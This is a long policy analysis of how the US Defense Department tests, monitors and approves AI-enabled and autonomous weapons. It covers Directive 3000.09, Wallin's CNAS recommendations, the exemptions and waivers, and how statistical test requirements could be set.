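The Pentagon's main advice to its testers is the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, on the grounds that these are "just software" and standard methods work. A Harpy's signal library would be excluded for this reason. The guidebook starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many learning components. The models can have hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and most of these have no plain meaning that a tester could check.

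*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, argues that opacity makes systems harder to test. Porter and colleagues reason that testers must know how a system decides before they can infer how it will behave in scenarios they haven't run. If a classifier recognises tanks by their shape, a tester can predict that it will work in a desert. If it relies on muddy tracks in the background, it may fail there, and its score on muddy test images will not show which cue it uses. The study recommends that testers build and check a model of what drives a system's decisions. It also recommends that the Pentagon obtain rights to contractors' decision software, because companies' secrecy had already made several otherwise understandable systems opaque.

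Repeating a test may add less evidence than it seems to. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, notes that most AI models are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Their results vary because of noisy sensors, missing data and the weather. Running such a model 299 times on one recording is in effect one trial. Simulation can supply millions of different inputs, but the result depends on how well the simulator copies the noise. The committee found that theory offers little guidance on how models behave when their data are corrupted, and that models often fail in brittle and counterintuitive ways.

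An enemy makes reliability harder to establish, because the enemy partly chooses the conditions in which a weapon is used. Suppose a weapon fails only against one unusual camouflage pattern, which appears on 1 per cent of vehicles. Random trials would correctly put its reliability at 99 per cent. If the enemy discovers the flaw and paints half its vehicles that way, reliability falls to 50 per cent without any change in the weapon. A single reliability figure does not capture this risk. Porter and colleagues suggest instead comparing how quickly an adversary can find a new way to fool the system with how quickly its owners can fix the flaw.

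The committee found that in 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing, buying and sustaining AI, and that nobody below the service's secretary and chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes. The 2025 guidebook fills part of the gap by bringing testers in from the start of development and by promoting formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a given property. These proofs work only for properties that can be defined precisely, such as a drone staying inside a boundary, and nobody can yet define "looks like a hospital" that precisely.

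The guidebook is advice, and according to the testing office's undated web page, approved policy was not yet available. Wallin's 2025 papers for CNAS propose remedies for several of these problems.

Rules for AI also work only if programmes admit to using it. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked programmes whether they involved AI, none said they did, though the center itself counted several hundred. They suggest that budgets or politics may have played a part. This problem affects the directive less than the guidebook, because most of the directive's testing rules apply to a weapon's autonomy whether or not it uses AI.

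### Retesting after a software change

The directive requires further testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Programmes must use automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, and must look for new operating states (modes such as searching, tracking or attacking). Each new or revised state must undergo its own tests, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. A change to the state transition matrix, the table of which mode can follow which, may require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

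These triggers suit software built from hand-written rules. Retraining a target classifier usually doesn't change the list of modes. The drone still goes from searching to tracking to attacking, but different objects now set off each step. It would be safer to treat any retraining of the part that recognises targets as a revised operating state. The general rule on changes already covers retraining, but it requires only "appropriate" tests, and a rushed programme could decide that a few simulations were appropriate.

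The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. For weapons that need senior review, the tests must show that this is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This makes sense because an outdated model becomes less reliable as the enemy adapts, but frequent updates leave less time to test each version. A programme that retrained its model every month and ran the full 299 trials each time would have to run about ten a day.

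Earlier tests remain useful after a model is retrained, because engineers can rerun them automatically. The National Academies committee considers this step, called regression testing, necessary whenever the military retrains a model under operational conditions. It detects the loss of abilities the old model had, but it doesn't show how the new model handles the situations that prompted the retraining, so fresh live trials are most useful for testing those. The new training data also need checking. The committee warns that corrupted or deliberately poisoned data can make a model much worse, possibly without anyone noticing.

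The same committee wanted the Air Force to write looser requirements for AI than for hardware and to update models faster, because the traditional process causes needless delay. The service can do this and still retest carefully only if it has already built the automated tests, simulators and stock of recorded data. In 2023 the committee judged that the Air Force was not prepared for continuous updates.

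### Monitoring after fielding

Since no test can cover every condition, the service that owns a weapon must keep monitoring for changes that require new tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets the standards for collecting the data. Weapons that need senior review must have a monitoring regime before they are fielded, and it must also cover changes in the data the weapon receives and in how troops use it.

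Monitoring has a large advantage over testing because the conditions are real, but nobody may know the right answer. Testers on a range know which emitter was the enemy radar, while operators may know only that something exploded after a strike 300 kilometres away. A munition that destroys itself also destroys its sensor data, unless it transmitted the data first.

The National Academies committee therefore wanted weapons to record their sensor data and behaviour and send both back in a form engineers can use for retraining. It warned that many commercial systems for doing this assume a constant, fast data connection, which forces often lack in a crisis or a war. Without that connection, monitoring would be weakest during the periods when conditions change most quickly.

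Porter and colleagues propose a way to collect such evidence before a weapon attacks anything on its own, which they compare to the training of junior doctors. The military would first field only the least risky function, under supervision. Meanwhile, the system would record what it would have done with the riskier functions. Ten patrols a day would yield 299 such trials in a month, all in the place where the weapon will operate. A person could compare each recorded choice with what was really there. Peacetime patrols would not show how an enemy would try to deceive the weapon, so the evidence would be stronger on the risk of accidents than on the risk of deception.

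*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft programme that would give Pentagon staff and contractors a new channel for reporting cases in which an AI system caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits or began to perform materially worse. They could also report weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. Such reports would help most with software flaws that many units share.

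## CNAS's proposals for testing AI-enabled systems

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), the first of Josh Wallin's two papers on testing, makes eight recommendations on how the Pentagon should design, buy and test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), which followed two months later, covers autonomous systems that have to work together.

The table lists the eight recommendations. The executive summary gives no cost estimates, so the last column shows where the costs would probably fall.

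| Recommendation | Problem | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| List the characteristics that make a system hard to test | Broad definitions of AI catch too much, and programmes under-report | Staff time to screen programmes |
| Require contractors to disclose design techniques | Testers may not know that a system contains AI | Higher contract prices |
| Place operators with developers early | Design changes cost more later | Trained operators' time away from their units |
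| Make systems explainable to operators early | Operators and testers reject behaviour they don't understand | Engineering time and perhaps some performance |
| Write testable measures for the AI ethical principles | Words such as "equitable" give testers nothing to measure | New measures and data for each type of system |
| Supply common, validated simulation tools | Contractors build overlapping tools of their own | Large spending at the start, then upkeep |
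| Revise performance measures with testers and operators | Technical scores may not predict results in combat | Reruns of tests against the new measures |
| Adapt test safety rules to AI and uncrewed systems | Rules written for crewed systems make tests less efficient | More crashed drones |

Wallin cites industry practice to support his recommendation to revise the measures, and the known expense of late design changes to support involving operators early. He uses a set of flight tests to argue for explainability. These are good reasons, but he cites no comparison between programmes that followed the advice and programmes that didn't, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

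### Screening systems by their characteristics

Wallin wants Pentagon officials to list the features that make a system unusually hard to test or maintain, then check each programme against the list. This would replace the Pentagon's reliance on a comprehensive definition of AI to decide which programmes need special attention. Programmes with those features could get extra money and oversight early, when errors are cheapest to fix.

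He names two such features, a lack of explainability and a sensitivity to training data. A study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) suggests a third, the size of the "state space", or the range of situations a system has to handle. According to the study, ordinary testing works for systems that apply a simple threshold or combine a few sensors, because their state space has few dimensions.

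Suppose a drone identifies enemy radars from three measurements, each with 100 possible values. It has a million possible inputs, and a computer could check them all. The number of possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has over 24,000 digits. A drone that recognises tanks from images would therefore have all three features, while the radar-hunting drone would have none. Testers could use standard methods on the radar-hunting drone, though it would still need senior review under Directive 3000.09 if it picked its own targets.

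Wallin's approach also avoids burdening older automation that engineers already understand well, but that exemption can be dangerous. The Patriot might have escaped extra scrutiny because people wrote its rules, yet its criteria for recognising missiles were too broad and its crews had little time to correct it. IDA also warns that machines may decide too quickly, or too far away, for people to oversee them adequately. If the Pentagon added that feature to the list, the list would cover the Patriot.

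The list would also need to account for harm. At the launch of *Safe and Effective*, Wallin worried that the Pentagon would get "bogged down in process" by treating all AI alike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He said testers should judge an AI system for personnel matters by very different criteria from those for a weapon. But both could depend on training data and be hard to explain, so a list that covered only those features would not distinguish them.

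In War on the Rocks, industry executives who acknowledge a commercial interest in selling autonomy call for shared definitions, because vendors apply "autonomous" to anything from an advanced autopilot to a fully independent system. Shared definitions would help buyers compare products, but they would help testers less, since two systems that both count as autonomous may need entirely different tests. Officials will still disagree under Wallin's approach, for example over whether a filter that engineers tuned on recorded data "depends on training data", but those disputes should be easier to settle than whether the filter is AI.

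### Hidden AI and contract terms

Officials can only screen a system if they know what is in it. Wallin calls a system "hidden AI" if its users or testers don't know it contains AI. This can happen without deceit. For example, a drone maker might buy a camera whose supplier has replaced a hand-written tracking program with a neural network. If nobody told the drone maker, the testers would plan for software whose rules an engineer could read.

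Wallin recommends contract terms that require companies to share information about their design techniques and engineering practices, including which elements use AI techniques that raise new concerns. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had tried voluntary reporting, and it failed. Under the contract terms, companies would still be describing their own products, but a false disclosure would be a breach. The terms would also have to bind subcontractors, or the camera in the example would remain undisclosed.

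The Pentagon had adopted a stronger rule three months earlier, though only for systems it already knows to be AI-enabled or autonomous. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of these systems, directs testers to work with programme managers on contracts that give testers access to training data, trained models and training methods. Testers could then examine a model, not just know that it exists. But a programme office that doesn't know its drone contains AI has no reason to apply the manual, so Wallin's disclosure rule would make the manual more useful.

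The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The Pentagon plans to extend it when test procedures for them mature. Until then, testers would find no procedure in the manual for a component of either kind, even if a company fully disclosed it.

Companies have reason to resist sharing their training data and methods, which may give them an advantage over competitors. Some might charge more or decline to bid. A cheaper rule would require every supplier to state which components were trained on data, but to give access to the models and data only for those that affect targeting or safety.

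### Early contact between operators, testers and developers

At the launch event on 9 April 2025, Wallin used an autonomous dogfighting program to illustrate the need for early contact. The program came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, according to the Belfer Center (2025), an AI agent decisively beat a highly skilled fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight. DARPA then put its program in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot aboard who could switch off the AI and land the plane.

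The program no longer performed as it had in the simulator. Wallin said that test pilots shut off the autonomy because of many of the novel behaviours that had excited the developers, ending the test "right from the beginning". He saw this as a problem of user acceptance and concluded that developers must talk to operators before operational testing.

His account allows for other explanations. The pilots may have distrusted safe manoeuvres, but some may have been dangerous for the people aboard. The program may also have learned tricks that worked only because the simulator was inaccurate. A pilot on the design team could have told engineers early which manoeuvres a safety pilot would refuse to sit through. That would have saved test flights, but it would not have corrected a faulty simulator.

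Wallin acknowledges that novel tactics may improve performance. If developers train away everything that surprises pilots, they may remove tactics that would win. He therefore asks developers to balance performance against the concerns of operators and testers, and to start early.

Explainability is easier to pursue if testers can measure it. The Pentagon's manual requires them to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. Testers could pause a simulated dogfight at random moments, ask pilots what the AI will do next and count the correct answers. If pilots scored poorly, developers would know there was a problem before a test pilot took off. A very high score might also be a problem if an enemy could predict the aircraft just as easily.

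Earlier contact also matters for choosing what to measure, because a technical score can be a poor guide to performance in combat. Suppose an image classifier mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank in 2 per cent of video frames, and a drone watches each lorry for 100 frames. If the errors were independent and the drone attacked after a single "tank" label, it would attack 87 per cent of the lorries. Errors in neighbouring frames are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 2 per cent. An operator who knew how the drone would watch its targets could ask developers to measure the share of civilian lorries attacked.

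Government bodies broadly agree with Wallin about early contact. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that weapons-testing policies require testers to help shape acquisition strategies and users to give continuing input. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations in the GAO's report, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published six months after Wallin's report, says that policy already calls for developmental testing to begin when officials write a system's requirements, but that testers have often played a minimal part in that work.

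Another policy asking for early contact may therefore have little effect. Programme managers would have to spend money and borrow operators at the start of a project, while much of the savings would come years later, perhaps under another manager. Wallin's proposal would probably work better if officials could not sign a development contract until operators and testers had reviewed the requirements.

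Close contact could also make testers less independent, since they may go easy on a system they helped design. The 2024 manual partly addresses this by requiring testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. Testers can then discuss what the system should achieve without revealing the cases they will use to check it.

### Turning the AI ethical principles into test requirements

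The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
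- Governable: a system does what its designers intended, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be disengaged or deactivated if it misbehaves.

Under the 2024 manual, all five are part of the evidence on whether a system is effective and suitable. But its glossary defines equitable AI only as AI that is fair and operates "in an unbiased manner", so two testers could run the same trials and reach opposite conclusions about whether a system is equitable.

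Wallin recommends that the offices responsible for these principles work with programme offices and engineers to write explicit guidance with measures that testers can apply. He accepts that the measures may be specific to each kind of system, so he wants testers to share case studies, as they have long done for crewed aircraft. Stumborg (2021) had already described his study, *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, as a first step in turning such principles into practical engineering requirements.

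Consider how "equitable" might apply to a drone that uses images to separate military vehicles from civilian ones. Testers and policy officials could build a requirement in four steps:

1. They choose the error that matters, which here is labelling a civilian vehicle as military.
2. They list the groups that the drone should treat alike, such as cars, buses, lorries, tractors and ambulances.
3. They set a limit for each group, for example that the drone may mislabel no more than 1 per cent of the vehicles in any of them.
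4. They specify the evidence, such as 95 per cent confidence on images that the developer has not seen.

The limit has to apply to each group because an average can hide a serious bias. Suppose a test uses 900 cars and 100 tractors, and the drone mislabels 0.5 per cent of the cars and 10 per cent of the tractors. Its overall error rate is 1.45 per cent, so it would meet an average limit of 2 per cent while mistaking one tractor in ten for a military vehicle. Requiring equal error rates would also be a mistake, since developers could comply by making the drone worse at recognising cars.

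Supporting the 1 per cent limit takes 299 images per group without an error, or 1,495 for all five. But a good drone, with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent in every group, would have a 78 per cent chance of making at least one error and failing. Testers could instead use 773 images per group and allow up to three errors in each, which supports the same claim. The good drone would then pass in all five groups about 96 per cent of the time. Collecting 3,865 images is feasible, but they need to show different vehicles and scenes rather than come from a few videos.

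The drone could also pass by never labelling anything as military, so a second requirement must set how many real military vehicles it has to find. Choosing the groups still takes judgement. If the groups left out the three-wheeled taxis common in one region, the drone could mistake all of them for military vehicles and still count as equitable. Local experts would help more with that choice than additional images would.

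Measurable limits would also protect the principle from changes in political language. The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook notes that a 2025 executive order seeks AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that the order may bring more attention to bias in testing. People may disagree about what the order means by bias, but testers can still measure the share of tractors that a drone mistakes for military vehicles.

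Only some of the principles can be measured by a system's performance. Testers could check part of "governable" by ordering a drone to stop in hundreds of simulated attacks and timing its response. "Responsible" is mostly about how people behave, so training records and clear lines of authority would be better evidence.

### Shared simulation tools

Wallin wants the Pentagon to give testers and contractors common, validated tools for modelling and simulation, possibly including shared models of the environment, friendly forces and enemy threats. If ten companies need to simulate the same enemy radar, the department could build and check one model instead of paying for ten. Testers could also compare rival products under the same simulated conditions.

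The GAO likewise recommends iterative testing with "digital twins", detailed computer models of a particular weapon. According to Federal News Network, a National Academies study of the Air Force called for more funding to simulate how algorithms might behave. The idea therefore has wide support among people who study military testing but faces two practical difficulties.

A simulation suitable for one purpose may be misleading for another. The Pentagon requires officials to accredit each model for a specific intended use. A radar model good enough to test whether a drone can avoid detection may leave out details that the drone's own classifier would rely on. Programmes could share the model, but each would still have to pay to check that it suited its purpose.

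A shared simulator also passes its errors on to everyone who uses it. If it showed tanks without the mud and camouflage nets they carry in war, every company that trained on it might build a classifier with the same weakness, whereas companies using separate simulators would make different mistakes. Testers using the same simulator wouldn't notice the problem. They could reduce this risk by keeping a second simulator that developers never use and checking both against live trials.

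### Safety rules for tests with no crew aboard

Test safety rules have to protect pilots and crews. Wallin recommends adapting them to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failed test of an uncrewed system may cost money and cause delays but puts fewer lives at risk. Standard 882E, for example, rates the loss of a $12 million drone as catastrophic, the same as a death.

More flexible rules would let testers accept failures that nobody would tolerate with a pilot aboard. If a $200,000 drone had a 1 per cent chance of crashing on each flight over an empty range, testers would lose about three drones in 299 flights, at a cost of about $600,000. That might be worth spending to learn how the drone fails.

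DARPA's dogfighting tests had a crew aboard, which made the tests safer but also limited them. The X-62A, the Air Force's aircraft for testing AI in flight, is a modified F-16 that carries people as safety monitors. In Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force*, the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School says that neither the crew nor the aircraft is ever really at risk. This safety presumably depends in part on the crew's readiness to switch off the AI early, and each time they do, the engineers can't see what it would have done next.

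Without a crew, a drone lacks the people most likely to notice trouble, and it can still kill someone on the ground. The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook warns that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when a machine acts on its own. Testers would need an independent way to stop the drone, such as a simple monitor that ends the flight if the drone approaches the edge of the range. They can build on the Department of Defense's (2021) safety guide for unmanned systems, which already covers potential mishaps and safe machine learning. Any relaxation of safety requirements should depend on how well the range can contain a failure, not only on whether the aircraft has a crew.

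### When autonomous systems have to work together

*Lessons in Learning* opens with a fictional battle in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees, and a commander sends two loitering munitions from different manufacturers to attack it. One identifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, while the other identifies it with high confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents a person from determining which is right, the munitions' batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

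Each munition might have passed its own tests. The danger comes from the lack of an agreed way to resolve disagreements between them. Wallin points out that drones could exchange their target classifications perfectly and still fail to agree on what to do.

According to a CNAS press release (2025), crewed systems benefit from intuition, training and communication, while autonomous systems cannot rely on informal coordination. Two pilots, for example, could talk a problem over, recall that a friendly convoy was due in the area, or hold fire because something seemed wrong. They would also have learned common procedures, even if they had never met. Developers of autonomous systems have to program coordination in advance, and they may work for competing companies.

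Many other unplanned interactions are possible. Two drones on a collision course might both climb to avoid each other and crash. One company's drone might dodge enemy fire with a sharp turn that another company's air-defence system classifies as the start of an attack. Two munitions might target the same vehicle and leave the one beside it untouched. Without a communications link, operators might not learn of these interactions until afterwards. Wallin warns that the risk grows as militaries plan to use hundreds or thousands of these systems.

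One possible rule for the scenario is that the munitions attack only if both identify the vehicle as an enemy. If each is right 95 per cent of the time for either kind of vehicle, and their errors are independent, the rule would cut the chance of attacking a friendly vehicle from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent but raise the chance of letting an enemy tank go from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent. If ten drones all had to agree, they would let 40 per cent of enemy tanks go, and an enemy would have to fool only one drone to protect a tank. If the manufacturers had trained their classifiers on the same images, both munitions might make the same mistake, and the rule would give much less protection.

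The right rule depends on whether the commander is more worried about losing friendly troops or letting the tank escape. The commander should choose the rule before launch, and both munitions have to apply it.

### Wallin's remedies for conflicts between systems

Wallin bases his recommendations on case studies of US military systems that did or did not work well together, and on a review of current work on autonomy. He places systems on a continuum according to how well they operate with each other. This is useful because some systems need to work together more closely than others. Two drones that only share airspace have to avoid collisions, while two that attack together also have to coordinate their targets.

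His most original recommendation is for behavioural standards. Existing technical standards mainly cover how machines connect and exchange messages. Behavioural standards would specify how machines act around each other, much as training and procedures do for people. They would cover, for example, how machines keep out of each other's way and line of fire.

Civil aviation shows that such standards can work. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, whichever company built the equipment. But the standard works only if everyone follows it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew obeyed its collision-avoidance system and the other obeyed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted its system. An enemy can also study military standards. If every American drone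 turned right to avoid a collision, an enemy could use that to steer them.

Wallin also recommends that the services make particular leaders responsible for compatibility between systems, and that testing authorities coordinate their policies and certify that systems work together well enough. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could do part of this work. Finally, he wants testers to use common simulation tools alongside live exercises, which he expects to push developers towards compatible designs even without direct coordination.

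Certification would require many tests, because 20 types of drone make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If each type received a software update every month and testers rechecked it against the other 19, they would have to run 380 pair tests a month. Retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the same launch event that updates may come in hours and days, and suggested that specially qualified people in combat units could test them. That would speed up testing of each drone, but units could end up with different versions of the same drone, which would create more pairs to test.

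Testers could run most pair tests in simulation and hold live trials for the combinations that commanders plan to use. A War on the Rocks article on testing describes large integrated tests as "complex, costly, and slow" and calls for smarter ways to anticipate interactions earlier. A behavioural standard would also reduce the work, because testers could check each drone against it before testing that drone with others.

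### Emergent behaviour and the directive

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of weapons, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers cannot know in advance what this behavior will be, but they can search for it, for example by running thousands of simulated missions with random starting conditions and having people examine the strangest results. The autonomy guidebook lists automated searches for outliers among its methods.

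It is less clear whether the requirement covers the interactions that concern Wallin. The 2024 manual defines emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour that arises from interactions between simple components "within a complex AI system", and two drones from different companies may not count as one system. Programmes also submit weapons for testing and review one at a time, so the second drone may not exist when the first is assessed. The National Security Commission on AI, an expert panel that Congress set up, warned in 2021 about unexpected effects when AI systems work in combination. A National Academies presentation lists emergent behaviour among autonomous systems as something that human evaluators would struggle to follow.

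The directive's rule on monitoring fielded weapons could close the gap, because it covers changes in the "operational environment". The Pentagon could state that the arrival of another autonomous system nearby counts as such a change. A service that bought a new drone would then have to find out which of its existing drones would fly alongside it, and test them together.

The manual also names a method that suits this purpose, differential testing, in which engineers give the same inputs to similar programs and treat any difference in the results as a sign of a possible fault. Testers could run the software of both munitions in Wallin's scenario on the same recorded images and collect the images of every vehicle that the two programs identified differently. Engineers could then study those images before a war, when there is time to find out which program was wrong. The method would miss any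 vehicle that both programs misidentified in the same way, so testers would still need images of vehicles whose identity they already knew.

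## How autonomous weapons are reviewed and approved

Directive 3000.09 requires testing, a legal review and trained operators for every weapon it covers. Most weapons that pick their own targets also need a senior review, in which three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. Whether a weapon goes through this review depends on exemptions, how its programme office describes it, and whether the review is waived for urgent needs.

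### The two reviews

Three officials must all approve a weapon at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

For the largest programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin engineering a weapon for production. For others it starts after the preliminary design review. Contractors can therefore build and fly an autonomous prototype before any senior official has reviewed it. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however it was bought. A prototype counts as fielded if a unit takes it to war, but not if the unit only takes it to an exercise.

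The table shows what the officials must verify at each stage, according to the Department of Defense's 2023 text.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it in the way the military plans to use the weapon | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within limits that fit the commander's intentions | No separate check |
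| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate check |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Protections are in place, and so is a monitoring regime |
| Testing | Plans exist, to a standard that fits the possible harm | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
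| Operators | No separate check | Training is available and in use, and crews can readily understand the controls |
| AI ethical principles | Plans exist to follow them | The military's use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The first review deals mostly with designs and plans, and the second with evidence. Only the first includes checks on time and area and on the risk to non-targets. The directive requires both reviews when the Pentagon will develop a weapon and then field it, so a foreign drone bought ready-made probably needs only the second. If so, no senior official would have to ask how the drone treats a neutral country's radar. The directive's general policy partly fills this gap by requiring tests showing that a weapon stays within its limits. Adding both checks to the second review would close it.

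Checking a weapon against the AI principles may be difficult. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches programmes about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons. Still, an official who approves fielding has to vouch for both alignment and monitoring, and would rely on programme offices like these for the facts.

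### Weapons that need no senior review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewless vehicles and vessels on operations.
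4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The second and third exemptions cover only weapons used against "materiel," the military's term for equipment. An autonomous weapon that targets people directly needs the review. But a crewed aircraft counts as equipment, so an exempt weapon can still kill people by mistake. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were defending troops against missiles, and a Patriot doing the same job today would fit the second exemption.

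The first three exemptions depend on how the military intends to use the weapon, which can change after it buys the weapon. The directive therefore makes combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field such as cyber warfare, responsible for obtaining approval before anyone uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover. For example, a commander would need approval to set a ship's defensive guns to fire at every boat in a harbour.

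Weapons exempt from senior review still go through the ordinary safety, legal and purchasing reviews, and the Pentagon is speeding these up for some of them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It also asks lawyers to finish their reviews within ten days and commanders to weigh the danger of delay. Delay can kill people when drones are attacking a base. But these shorter checks are nearly all that remains for exempt weapons, and much will depend on what officials count as the same use, since a gun that is safe at a desert outpost may be dangerous beside an airport.

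### How a weapon reaches the reviewers

The 2023 version of the directive made checking whether a programme needs senior review part of the purchasing process. It directs the under secretary for acquisition to require a written record whenever a programme claims one of the four exemptions, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box that programmes must tick.

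Someone must record an answer to the question, but nobody outside the programme has to agree with it. A programme office can ask for advice from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 version of the directive created. Its members must be federal employees or serving members of the military, and they represent the under secretaries, the Pentagon's lawyers, its chief AI officer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and several parts of the Joint Staff. The group also supports the senior officials during a review, but it does not decide anything, so the Pentagon's chief operational tester has no vote on the weapon. It advises the services only when they ask.

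The 2023 version also has a flowchart, which Scharre calls very helpful. It has four questions:

- Does an earlier approval cover the weapon, or does the military intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
- Is it an operator-supervised defence, against equipment, for places or platforms with people aboard?
- Is it an operator-supervised defence, against equipment, for crewless vehicles or vessels?
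- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?

A single "yes" on the chart sends a weapon back to the ordinary purchasing rules, and four "no" answers send it to senior review. A new radar-hunting drone like the Harpy would get four "no" answers because nobody has approved it before, it picks its own targets, it attacks instead of defending, and it carries a warhead. The chart is less helpful for a drone like the Altius because the answer to the first question depends on the drone's intended use.

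### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Scharre describes this as an escape clause from the whole approval process. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver, and it does not require a later review or public notice of the waiver.

The waiver covers only the rules on approval. A weapon that receives one must still meet the requirements for testing, legal review and operator training, which are in other parts of the directive. Those requirements would probably have less effect, though, because the officials who would have checked the evidence are no longer involved.

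The 2012 directive said that the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could request a waiver. The 2023 version lists four officials joined by "or". Scharre notes that, in theory, any one of them can now request a waiver from the deputy secretary without the others.

Letting one approver request a waiver alone weakens the rule that all three must agree. Suppose the under secretary for policy refuses to approve a loitering munition because it was tested too little, while the under secretary for acquisition wants it in a war zone within weeks. Read literally, the 2012 text let the under secretary for policy block a waiver as well, but now the under secretary for acquisition can request one alone. The practical effect is uncertain, since the deputy secretary outranks the under secretaries and can pressure them anyway. But under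 the old wording, a determined deputy had to overrule someone openly, which would have left a clearer record of the disagreement.

### What the 2023 version loosened and tightened

Scharre's line-by-line commentary makes it possible to sort the changes to the review by their effect.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised defence of a base | People had to be at the weapon's location | The weapon can be elsewhere on a network | Looser |
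| Supervised defence of crewless vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt | Looser |
| Asking for a waiver | Three officials, joined by "and" | Any one of four | Looser |
| Changing an approved weapon | No guidance on which changes matter | New review after a substantial change | Tighter |
| Claiming an exemption | No record | Written record at both stages | Tighter |
| Risk to non-targets | No specific check | A check before formal development | Tighter |
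| Monitoring after fielding | No specific check | A check before fielding | Tighter |
| Unusual purchasing routes | Left open | Testing and fielding rules apply to every route | Tighter |

Other changes are administrative. The Pentagon split its acquisition office in two in 2018, so one of the resulting offices now takes part in each review. The military approver also changed from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, named in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), to the vice chairman, though Scharre's commentary lists the vice chairman as an approver under both versions.

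Most of the tighter rules apply to weapons that undergo the review, and two of the looser rules reduce the number of weapons that need it. A loitering munition that hunts for tanks now gets tougher scrutiny than it would have in 2012, while a supervised defensive weapon, the kind of autonomous weapon the United States has used for decades, gets less.

The change to networked defence is easy to justify on military grounds, because a launcher on a hill 20 kilometres away may protect a base better than one inside the fence. But nobody can shut down the remote launcher by hand. The drafters could have kept some of the old safeguard by requiring a way to disable remote launchers that doesn't depend on the software controlling their fire.

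### A defensive weapon on a crewless ship

The 2012 directive would have required senior approval for the Navy to put a defence system like Aegis on a crewless vessel that sails with a fleet, with a sailor on another ship supervising the system by radio. Scharre notes that the 2023 version requires no special approval if an operator supervises the system, it attacks only equipment and it is defending a deployed vessel.

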